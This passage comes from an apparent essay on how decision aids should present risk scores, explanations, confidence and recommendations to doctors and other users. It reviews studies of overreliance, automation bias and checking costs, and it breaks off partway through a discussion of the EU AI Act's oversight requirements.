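For many questions, it is better to skip the attribution and query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A screen could let the doctor untick drug A and see the score fall to 0. This would correct the idea that stopping drug A only halves the score, though it would show her how the program responds, not how the patient would.

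Lipton asks researchers who offer an explanation to state its purpose and provide evidence that the explanation achieves it. For a decision aid, that means testing how the explanation affects decisions. Researchers could give some doctors the result alone, others the result with an approximate account and a short lesson on its limits, and a third group the result with the same lesson and an equally plausible account taken from another patient. If the third group did as well as the second, any benefit would not be coming from the account's content. The cases should include wrong advice and misleading accounts, and the researchers should count corrective and detrimental overrides separately. They could also ask each doctor to predict what the program would show if the patient stopped taking drug A. A doctor who understood the limits of "½" would not answer "half the risk" without checking.

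## Non-decomposable displays and the grounds for relying on them

A hospital might decide that no available explanation of its aid is accurate enough to show, and display only the 40%, as on screen C. The doctor can't check how the program reached that figure, so if she relies on it, she needs some other reason to think it is right.

### What the doctor can do with a bare 40%

In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article from the research lab of the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) splits the user's task into understanding an output and evaluating it. To understand a score, the user has to know its scale and which values count as critical. For example, a doctor can understand a score of 40% if she knows that it is the chance of infection and that the hospital treats everyone above 30%.

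She can evaluate the score by comparing it with her own estimate. Suppose she has examined the patient and thinks the risk is about 10%. She can accept the 40%, keep her 10%, or settle somewhere in between, but nothing on the screen helps her decide how much weight to give the program. If she gives it more than two-thirds of the weight, the result is above 30% and the patient gets antibiotics.

The doctor also can't correct one part of the score and keep the rest. Barot argues that this makes scores hard to review, because a user who wants to propose a better number usually has to redo the inference that produced the first one. To replace 40% with 18%, the doctor would have to do the whole calculation that the aid was supposed to do for her.

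Other bare outputs can be easier to reject than a score. A patient's penicillin allergy is enough to reject the recommendation "give penicillin". Almost any score in the middle of the scale looks reasonable, and a score rarely conflicts with any single fact unless it is extreme, such as a 2% risk for a patient who is obviously very ill.

But the doctor only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 30%, so she doesn't always need a more accurate estimate. If the program had shown 90%, even a large correction might not change her decision.

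### Forecasts that people changed or ignored

Researchers have studied this problem for decades in business forecasting. A program forecasts next month's sales from past sales, and a manager can change the forecast. Managers often know something that isn't in the program's data, such as a planned promotion, just as the doctor knows about the steroid tablets.

Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, had people forecast sales that special events sometimes disturbed. They varied the complexity of the sales pattern, the amount of random noise, how noticeable and informative the clue about the event was, and whether and how people saw the program's forecast. Seeing the forecast improved people's judgments under some conditions, but they changed it when it was highly reliable and ignored it when it would have been an ideal starting point for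 an adjustment.

Barot blames the format, arguing that people could not easily evaluate or contest a bare figure. That may be part of the explanation, but people also change forecasts for other reasons. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) cites studies in which forecasters saw patterns in random noise and adjusted for them. It also reports that forecasters in some companies make small changes merely to justify their role. Showing these people the parts of the forecast might not stop them from changing it.

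Real companies spend a lot of time changing forecasts. Goodwin and colleagues describe a food company whose managers changed 91% of the program's forecasts. A pharmaceutical company spent about 80 person-hours a month on meetings to agree on changes, and the changes improved only 51.3% of its forecasts.

The size of a change is some guide to its quality. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, managers' changes improved accuracy at three of the four. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people usually have a good reason for a large change, such as a promotion left out of the program's forecast.

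Goodwin and colleagues tested a ban on small changes in an experiment where people forecast demand for 41 months, nine of which had promotions. One group could not make small changes, another got advice on when to make changes, and a third had neither. The ban reduced unnecessary changes, but it also discouraged useful ones and encouraged excessive ones, so accuracy fell. The advice encouraged people to use the system more sensibly, but they often ignored it, and it did not improve accuracy either.

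A milder measure worked better in an earlier experiment. Goodwin (2000) found that people who had to give a reason for their changes made fewer unnecessary ones and just as many useful ones. A hospital could do the same with screen C by asking the doctor for a reason before she overrides it. "The patient takes steroids" is easier to write down than a vague feeling that 40% is too high.

Giving forecasters more information doesn't reliably help. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal gave people the average effect of past promotions along with a baseline forecast and other material. The other material distracted them from the average, and they misinterpreted the information they were given.

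### Risk scores for bail and loans

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested bare scores on a larger scale. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would miss court or be arrested again, and 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. All were lay people recruited online, and each judged 40 real cases.

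Some participants saw only a description of each case, and others also saw a program's risk score. The remaining groups saw the score already filled in as the answer, after they had made their own estimate, with an explanation, or followed by the real outcome.

Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 40% scores 0.84 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Higher scores are better, unlike the error scores in the house-price experiment.

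| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| **No risk score** | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| **Bare risk score** | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| **Own estimate first, then risk score** | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| **Risk score, then real outcome** | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| **Program alone** | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The bare score clearly helped, closing nearly half the gap between unaided people and the program for defendants and about two-thirds for loans. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. In every group, people did worse than the program alone.

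Green and Chen also checked whether people relied more on the score when it was more accurate. They tested five ways of showing the score on two kinds of case, which gave ten combinations. People relied more on more accurate scores in one combination, loans with explained scores. They relied less on them in three, and the other six showed no significant relationship. People also couldn't judge the program's overall accuracy.

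This test was hard on participants. If the program gives a defendant a 30% risk of missing court and he then misses it, the score counts as poor even if 30% was the right figure. To rely on it less, a participant would have had to foresee something that the program couldn't. Only the participants who saw real outcomes had direct evidence of the program's accuracy. But judges and doctors often decide without that evidence too, so the result still suggests that a score alone does little to help its user tell good scores from bad.

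In the experiment, people also applied the scores unevenly. When the bare score was higher than their unaided estimates, they moved about halfway towards it for black defendants (0.50, where 1 means adopting the score completely) but hardly at all for white defendants (0.12). The program did not use race. Asking people for their own estimate first cut this gap from 0.38 to 0.07, so the hospital might do well to hide the 40% until the doctor has entered an estimate.

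### A tested track record

A doctor who can't inspect an aid's result for today's patient can ask how well the aid did on earlier patients. Its record is good evidence if those patients were like hers, but even a large trial may include few patients like that.

Suppose the hospital tests the aid's treat-or-wait advice on 1,000 patients, and the advice is right for 800. Only 20 of the 1,000 take steroids, and the advice is right for 14 of those. That is 70%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The hospital can't tell whether the aid is much worse than usual for patients on steroids or slightly better. It would need to test the aid on many more of these patients, and to repeat the test if the laboratory changed its equipment.

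### Calibrated confidence

A risk estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. Among 1,000 patients for whom the program shows 40%, about 400 should turn out to be infected, and the same must hold for every other figure. The hospital can check this from its records without knowing how the program works.

A program can be well calibrated without being useful. On a ward where 10% of patients have an infection, a program that shows 10% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor identify which ones are infected.

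Nor does calibration say whether the data for one patient were sound. Suppose the faulty counting machine affected 50 of the 1,000 patients for whom the program shows 40%, and that their real risk is 18%:

| White-cell count | Patients shown 40% | Infected | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 950 | 391 | 41% |
| **Faulty** | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The program is perfectly calibrated at 40%, but for 50 of the patients given that figure, it is more than twice the real risk. All 50 get antibiotics under the hospital's 30% rule, though 41 of them have no infection. The doctor sees 40% for patients in both rows.

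Many aids also show their confidence, the estimated chance that their answer is right, which can help a user decide when to follow the answer. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on the half of cases where it is confident and 65% on the other half. A doctor who is right 75% of the time on both halves could follow the aid when it is confident and otherwise decide for herself. She would then be right 85% of the time, more often than she or the aid would be alone. The gain disappears if the aid's hard cases are just as hard for her, so that she is also right on only 65% of them.

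Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, tested confidence displays with 112 people, who guessed from eight facts whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year. They chose cases so that the model was right 75% of the time and people and the model were each confident in half the cases, though not always the same ones. Showing the model's confidence was enough to improve people's accuracy. Explanations improved their understanding of the model, which could matter to a hospital whose doctors refuse to use an aid they don't understand. People's confidence in their own judgment also significantly affected how accurate they were with the model's help.

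In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) showed a program's confidence to people choosing a prescription drug plan, in formats that included cartoon faces. The format did not affect trust, and people did no better with a confidence display than without one. Price suggests that whether such displays help may depend on the type of decision, and recommends testing them against no display before installing them.

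### Known failures and training on examples

The hospital could also tell doctors where the aid goes wrong. Barot lists information that developers can supply, including the setting they designed the program for, its known limitations and the tasks it does badly. A line under the 40%, such as "does not take steroid treatment into account", would warn the doctor that the figure may be too high for her patient, though she still wouldn't know by how much. Developers can list only the failures that somebody has found, so the list wouldn't include this morning's broken counting machine.

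Users may recognise failures more easily if they have practised on examples. Barot describes a training method by Mozannar and colleagues (2022) for people working with programs that answer questions about passages of text. The examples covered cases where the program was confident and right, confident and wrong, or unsure. People who had this training were better at deciding when to leave a question to the program. The hospital's training for the infection aid could include several past patients on steroids whose risk the program had overestimated. This works only if the doctor can see what the failures have in common, and the doctor may not be able to tell a faulty white-cell count from an accurate one.

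Green and Chen found that showing people what happened in each case can backfire. In the group that saw real outcomes, 42.9% of people matched the program's score for the first defendant, but on average only 26.4% did for the rest. Many moved their estimates towards 0% or 100%, apparently because every outcome they saw was either yes or no.

When judging defendants, people who made their own estimate before seeing the program's score did better even on that first estimate, scoring 0.772 compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score. Green and Chen think the program's scores on earlier cases had trained them.

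### Whether reliability is enough

All these substitutes can give the doctor grounds to think the aid is usually right. Philosophers disagree about whether that justifies relying on it.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Juan Durán is a prominent defender of this approach for computer systems. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out a similar argument for medicine and calls its conclusion the Validation View. According to this argument, doctors are justified in prescribing some drugs that nobody fully understands because the drugs have done well in randomised trials. An opaque program could pass equally strict tests, and if it does, a doctor is justified in using its output without an explanation.

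One objection to the Validation View is that an aid can be reliable on average but unreliable for the patient in front of the doctor, as with the 50 patients with a faulty count. A defender can reply that the same is true of drugs, since a drug that helps most patients may harm a few. That is true, but doctors often know which patients those are, because the leaflet lists the conditions and other medicines that make the drug dangerous. Doctors would be in a similar position with an aid that came with a list of known failures and separate test results for patients on steroids. So the objection seems to call for better testing, and doesn't by itself show that doctors need explanations.

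Faulty data are a harder problem for the defender of these displays, because a leaflet written in advance can't cover a machine that broke this morning. To catch such a fault, the doctor needs to see which laboratory results the program read for this patient. But the hospital could list those results under the 40% figure without explaining how the program combined them.

Holm makes a different objection, based on what doctors owe their patients. Holm accepts that testing may be enough for some decisions, but in shared decision-making the doctor and patient are supposed to weigh the options together using the same information. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque program ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. She will want to know why this is better than less drastic treatment, and telling her that the program is usually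 right doesn't answer that question. Holm concludes that doctors need an explanation of the output for decisions like this.

Critics doubt that current explanations give people good grounds for relying on a program's output. A heat map doesn't show what mattered about the highlighted part of a scan, and a doctor will tend to assume that the program noticed what she would have noticed. Such explanations are also only approximations. Holm replies that the ideal gas law is a simplification too, yet it helps people understand how real gases behave. But scientists know when the gas law fails, and Holm accepts that methods for explaining programs still have to meet the standard of tested scientific models.

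The patient with breast cancer may not need an explanation of the program. She needs reasons for the operation, such as how much it lowers the chance that the cancer returns and what side effects it has. Her doctor may be able to find these in research on the treatments, even if the program stays opaque. A doctor who can't find such reasons should hesitate to recommend the operation, however good the program's record is.

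Holm adds that no prediction can settle a treatment decision alone, because the decision also depends on what the patient values. A patient might refuse a treatment that would stop her doing something she loves. The hospital's 30% threshold in the infection case also involves a value judgment, because it reflects how bad the hospital thinks an untreated infection is compared with an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Even a perfectly accurate risk estimate of 40% would not show that the threshold was right.

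### Recommendations with no correct answer to check

Compiling a track record or checking calibration requires knowing the correct answers, but people also ask language models for advice on questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Models can report how confident they are, but *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* notes that they are often overconfident, and that a model may report high confidence in an answer, then reverse it when asked again.

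The paper proposes looking at how far a recommendation holds up when the question changes. It calls this scope of support "epistemic warrant" and divides it into four categories:

| Category | Where the recommendation has support |
|---|---|
| **No warrant** | Not even for the original question |
| **Conditional warrant** | For the original question, but not for every reasonable narrower version |
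| **Basic warrant** | For every reasonable narrower version, but not for every reasonable broader or related one |
| **Strong warrant** | For all of these |

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so the method estimates it from the model's behaviour. It first repeats the question ten times. Then it changes the wording but not the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or having the model pick the worse one. Next it uses eight narrower questions, such as one about engineering students, and eight broader or related ones, such as one about high-school students. The recommendation fails a stage if the model's preference changes even once. If the model recommends a laptop consistently but switches to a tablet for art students, the recommendation gets conditional warrant.

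The researchers tested the method on 40 questions for which they and outside experts had fixed the expected categories in advance. For all six models, the average category never fell as the expected category rose, and the trend was significant for five. They also tested seven models on 100 everyday and professional questions. Recommendations with stronger warrant tended to be on questions where people answering independently agreed more. This relationship was significant for six of the seven models, and the models' stated confidence did not fully explain it.

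These results suggest that the categories are meaningful, but people can agree and still be wrong. A model with a steady bias, such as always choosing the more expensive option, could pass every stage. The result also depends on the number of questions. A model that gives the opposite answer 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of completing ten repetitions without a reversal. The paper acknowledges that an assignment of strong warrant shows only that no reversal appeared in the tests. If the original question contains a faulty laboratory result, the variations may all repeat it.

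For a doctor, the individual reversals may be more useful than the category. Suppose a model recommends that an elderly patient recover at home instead of in hospital, but the recommendation changes if the patient lives alone. The doctor then knows to ask whether the patient lives alone, even though the output includes no reasons.

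## Experiments that compare formats, and the cost of checking

A doctor with a full ward doesn't have time to check every output from the infection aid. She could follow it every time, accept its mistakes and spend the time saved on her patients. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how the outputs are presented, because mistakes are much easier to find in some formats than in others.

### When checking pays

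Suppose a share *e* of the aid's advice is wrong. A doctor who checks catches a share *d* of the wrong advice, but she also mistakenly overrides a share *r* of the right advice. Each wrong decision costs *L*, and checking one piece of advice costs *c* in effort, measured in the same units. Compared with following the aid every time, her average gain per patient is

gain = *e d L* − (1 − *e*) *r L* − *c*.

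Here *e d L* is the harm she prevents and (1 − *e*) *r L* is the harm she causes. If we leave out the effort, this is the earlier test of whether a user is more accurate than the aid.

The numbers below are illustrative. The aid is wrong 10% of the time, a wrong decision costs 100, and both doctors override 5% of the aid's correct advice.

| | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
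| **Harm prevented** | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| **Harm caused** | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Gain before effort** | +3.5 | −1.5 |

The doctor who catches 30% of errors would do better to follow the aid without checking, even if checking took no effort. She would have to catch more than 45% for checking to be worthwhile. The doctor who catches 80% should check only if the effort is less than 3.5.

The same doctor could be in either column, depending on the screen. A doctor using screen B can correct a faulty white-cell count with one subtraction. Checking screen C takes longer and probably finds fewer mistakes, so deferring to it may be a sensible response to a bad display.

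Showing more detail can also make decisions worse, because it gives the doctor more to doubt. If the doctor who catches 80% of errors starts overriding 10% of right advice instead of 5%, the number of times she overrides right advice doubles to 9, and checking does more harm than good.

The losses are rarely equal in practice. A hospital that treats every patient above a 30% risk is in effect counting a missed infection as 7/3 times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, since only that ratio makes treating and waiting equally costly at 30%. Call the losses 70 and 30, and suppose the aid is wrong 10% of the time whether it advises waiting or treating:

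| Gain before effort | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking the advice to wait** | +4.25 | +0.75 |
| **Checking the advice to treat** | −0.75 | −2.25 |

Even the better doctor shouldn't check advice to treat, because when she overrides correct advice, infected patients go without antibiotics. A designer with limited space should put the supporting detail next to advice to wait.

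This reasoning depends on rates that a doctor seldom knows and that can change. If a fault in the laboratory raised the aid's error rate from 10% to 20%, checking would become worthwhile in the first example even for the doctor who catches only 30% of errors (a gain of 2 before counting the effort). But a doctor who has stopped checking is unlikely to notice the change, so somebody at the hospital has to keep testing a sample of the aid's advice.

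Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested a cost-benefit account of this kind in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much participants could earn, and all three affected overreliance. Explanations reduced it when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. This supports the idea that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort, though a maze is unusual in that anyone can see whether a suggested path runs into a wall.

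### Automation bias and complacency

People also fail to check when checking is easy. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simple flight simulation with gauges that were always right. Some students also had an aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, the students who had it followed the instruction about 65% of the time.

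An omission error is missing a problem because an aid didn't report it, and a commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice. Automation bias can produce both. A screen that shows only "start antibiotics" exposes the doctor mainly to commission errors. Screen A has no recommendation, but a doctor who reads its three findings and doesn't look for a fourth can still make an omission error, just as a pilot can be misled by the missing traffic warning for Hanover.

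Complacency is a related problem in which people monitor an automated system too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. The conclusion about training seems right for general warnings to be careful, but perhaps too pessimistic about training people on specific failures, which helped users in the study by Mozannar and colleagues.

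Missing a fault doesn't prove that someone was complacent. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argue that researchers must first work out how often a person ought to check, since even the best strategy will miss some faults. A doctor who rarely checks an excellent aid may be checking often enough. But the students who ignored accurate gauges are harder to excuse, since looking at a gauge takes almost no effort.

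### Findings or recommendations

The classic experiments on format come from aviation and the military. They compare aids that describe a situation with aids that recommend what to do about it.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two displays meant to help pilots respond to ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had a status display, which showed where ice was forming; nine had a command display, which showed what to do; and nine had no aid.

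Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the display was accurate, but worse when it was wrong, especially with the command display. Wrong information also did more harm in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

A likely reason is that pilots can compare a diagnosis such as "ice on the tail" with how the aircraft is handling. An instruction to change the power or flaps is harder to test this way, because the pilot must first guess the diagnosis behind it. Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

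*Status or recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) found a similar pattern in an air-defence task, where unreliable recommendations did more harm than unreliable descriptions of the aircraft.

*Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) also varied the aid's reliability. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly artillery units. In one condition, the aid supplied relevant information, such as distances, and left the choice to the user. In the others, it ranked all the options, showed only the best few, or recommended one. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

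Reliable support of every kind made decisions faster. With the 80% aid, the aid's mistakes reduced accuracy more when it ranked or recommended options than when it only supplied information. With the 60% aid, mistakes reduced accuracy for both kinds. One explanation for the first result, based on the checking model, is that people who expect few errors have less reason to look for them. The model also implies that a hospital can't assume making an aid more reliable will make its remaining mistakes easier to catch.

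Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked properly. When the system failed, people with more automation performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

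Whether findings are the better choice still depends on how often the aid fails. Suppose, again using illustrative numbers, that people with a list of findings decide correctly in 88% of the cases the aid gets right and 70% of the cases it gets wrong, and that people with a recommendation decide correctly in 96% and 38%, respectively.

| The aid is right | Correct decisions with findings | Correct decisions with a recommendation |
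|---|---|---|
| **60% of the time** | 81% | 73% |
| **80% of the time** | 84% | 84% |
| **95% of the time** | 87% | 93% |

Researchers need plenty of wrong advice to study how people handle it, so the aids they test often fail far more frequently than a hospital would accept. An experiment with an aid that is right 60% of the time could favour presenting findings, and that result could be misleading for an aid that is right 95% of the time. However, an average can hide the cases that matter most. For example, a few extra stalls in an aircraft could easily outweigh the benefit of many slightly better landing approaches.

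The trade-off may also be weaker among professionals doing realistic work. In *The absence of degree of automation trade-offs in complex work settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Such operators know their plant well and work in a crew, so they may have other ways to notice when the automation is wrong.

### A chatbot and a dashboard

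A newer choice of format is between a dashboard that people search themselves and a chatbot that answers their questions. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested both with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. The dashboard showed charts, filters and trends, and the chatbot was built on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Both used the same simulated data about machines, alarms and maintenance.

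Every manager did three tasks of increasing complexity. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required combining more pieces of information.

| | Chatbot: accuracy | Dashboard: accuracy | Chatbot: time | Dashboard: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easiest task** | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| **Middle task** | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
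| **Hardest task** | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Overall, neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the two interfaces. But the chatbot's advantage on both measures shrank significantly from the easiest task to the hardest. On the harder tasks, the dashboard was slightly faster on average, but not reliably. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once, while chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them.

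Managers who used the chatbot also reported less mental workload in all three tasks, although the gap was less than half as large on the hardest task as on the easiest. On the hardest task, they got only about half the available marks, so they may have needed some of the effort the chatbot saved them.

Although the managers with the chatbot felt less burdened, they were not significantly more willing than those with the dashboard to act on the tool's answers alone. They were more willing to rely on what they had learned if they could verify it with another analytical tool (p = .009). Both results describe what managers said they would do. The experiment did not record how often they accepted a false answer from the chatbot, so it can't be used to determine which interface leads to more overreliance.

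These results have other limitations. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity with the dashboard could explain part of its recovery. The final analysis excluded 100 of the 234 people who started the main study because they left, broke the rules or failed attention checks. A stronger language model might do better on the hardest task, though comparing many figures through a conversation would probably still be awkward.

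### Judging before or after the advice

A designer can also keep the same display and change when the advice appears. The doctor might have to enter her own estimate before the program shows its 40%. The designer hopes she will then think properly about the patient and have something to compare the figure with.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, found that measures such as asking people for their own answer first reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the measures that worked best. Green and Chen's lay participants also did slightly better when they made their own estimates first.

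Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to decide whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw each student's grades, exams, family background and payment record. About half saw a simulated AI's prediction immediately. The others answered first, then saw the prediction and could change their answer. Half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction.

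The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73%. People who answered before seeing its prediction were initially right 67% of the time. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was also 73%.

Answering first significantly increased overreliance (p = .001), with or without explanations. It multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by an estimated 1.6, so someone who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong predictions would accept about 51%. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion.

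That explanation is only a guess, and the result rests on four wrong predictions that were the same for everyone. The participants also had nothing at stake. Still, the finding counts against making a first answer compulsory, and requiring one also took longer (16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8).

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording their findings first may have made them defend those findings.

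In the checking model's terms, the radiologists caught more errors but overrode more right advice, which improves decisions if the aid is poor but worsens them if it is good. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the aid's clearly changes how much they follow it, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps them tell right advice from wrong. A hospital that wants to use this method should test it on its own doctors, with its own aid.

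The order also changed how people reacted to explanations. On a five-point scale, people who answered first reported more trust with explanations than without them (3.34 against 3.20), while people who saw the prediction immediately reported less (3.09 against 3.25). Results from an experiment that uses one order may therefore not apply to a system that uses the other. Reported trust was only weakly correlated with how often people agreed with the AI (*r* = .25).

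### Soldiers who preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested whether commanders will approve whatever a targeting system recommends, as writers on military AI often warn. Its two experiments used a detailed replica of a real targeting aid with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use advice because it comes from a machine, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations, according to the paper's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

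*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same work, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an aid, but more detailed information eliminated this gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

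People can be less willing to follow a machine than a human and still rely too much on the machine. Suppose soldiers approved 70% of unjustified strikes recommended by an officer and 60% of those recommended by the aid. They would be more sceptical of the aid but would still approve most of its bad recommendations. Reducing this aversion helps only if the recommendations people then accept are good. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues showed that extra information can make people agree more with both right and wrong advice.

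People have more time and fewer distractions in an experiment than in a war. In 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. People become more complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, so soldiers who are sceptical in a survey might still approve targets quickly when they have hundreds to get through.

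*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) points out that there is still little evidence about how armed forces interact with AI. According to Defense One (2026), the study compared automation bias and algorithm aversion among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 demographically similar members of the public. Defense One also reports one of the study's hypotheses, that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty advice. Whether soldiers follow an aid too readily or not readily enough probably depends on the task, the stakes and the time they have, so designers can't safely assume either.

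### What changes along with the format

None of these comparisons changes the format and nothing else:

| Study | Main comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Sarter and Schroeder** | Where the ice is, or what to do about it | The command display also selects the action |
| **Rovira and colleagues** | Information, or ranked and recommended options | The aid also evaluates the options |
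| **Figliè and colleagues** | Dashboard or chatbot | The same data are available, but the chatbot selects and combines them |
| **Spillner and colleagues** | Advice before or after a first answer | The information is the same, but people spend longer and commit to an answer |
| ***Black Box Warfare*** | An aid or human analysts | The source differs, and explanations add information |

Sarter and Schroeder's result is therefore good evidence about what happens when an aid goes from describing a problem to choosing a response. It is weaker evidence about screens A, B and C, because none of them chooses a treatment. The aversion is even weaker evidence about format, because the soldiers were reacting to who or what supplied the information.

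The purest comparisons of format present the same information in different ways, as Coury and Boulette's did by showing the same four readings as digits and as a polygon. Researchers can't do this with screens B and C, because B gives the doctor extra information by showing the contributions. If she does better with B, she may have understood how the 40% arose, or the screen may only have reminded her of the white-cell count.

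Varying the findings and the overall result separately would help to distinguish these explanations. One group of doctors would get only the ordinary chart, and the other three would also get highlighted findings, the risk figure, or both. Zhang's simulator study used this design with hints and recommendations, but it had only about eight pilots per group.

Suppose a larger version of the experiment found these rates of correct decisions, which are invented:

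| | No risk figure | Risk figure |
|---|---|---|
| **No highlighted findings** | 70% | 78% |
| **Highlighted findings** | 74% | 84% |

A study that compared the findings alone with the risk figure alone would report a 4-point advantage for the figure, and a hospital might then drop the findings. The full table shows that the findings add 4 points without the figure and 6 points with it, so the hospital should keep both. Researchers would need to make a separate table for cases where the figure was misleading, because a combination that helps on average could still make the doctor slower to notice a faulty count.

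## What the law requires a reviewer to be able to see

A doctor reviewing a risk score needs different information from the patient it describes. The doctor has to decide within minutes whether to follow the score. The patient may want to know later why she didn't get antibiotics, and whether she can object. Some laws deal with the reviewer and others with the person affected, so a display can satisfy one law without helping to meet another. Neither EU nor US law names the three formats, so judging whether a screen complies takes some interpretation.

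### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets the EU's general rules for AI, including design requirements for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the company that develops a system (the provider) from the organisation that uses it (the deployer), such as a hospital or a bank.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Annex III includes systems that affect access to essential services, a category that covers credit scoring. The infection aid would probably get the later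 date if it counts as a medical device.

Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must give the system's tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could change it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people.

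A warning about steroids could therefore appear in the instructions, but these go to the hospital, and the doctor on duty may never read them. Article 13 also requires information relevant to explaining an output only "where applicable", so it doesn't clearly oblige a provider to break the 40% into parts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* sets a more ambitious aim, that deployers should understand how the system works. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they don't create duties by themselves.

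Article 14 comes closer to the screen, because it concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interpret the output correctly, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. They must also be able to stop the system. Three of these abilities depend heavily on the format:

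| What the doctor must be able to do | Screen A | Screen B | Screen C |
|---|---|---|---|
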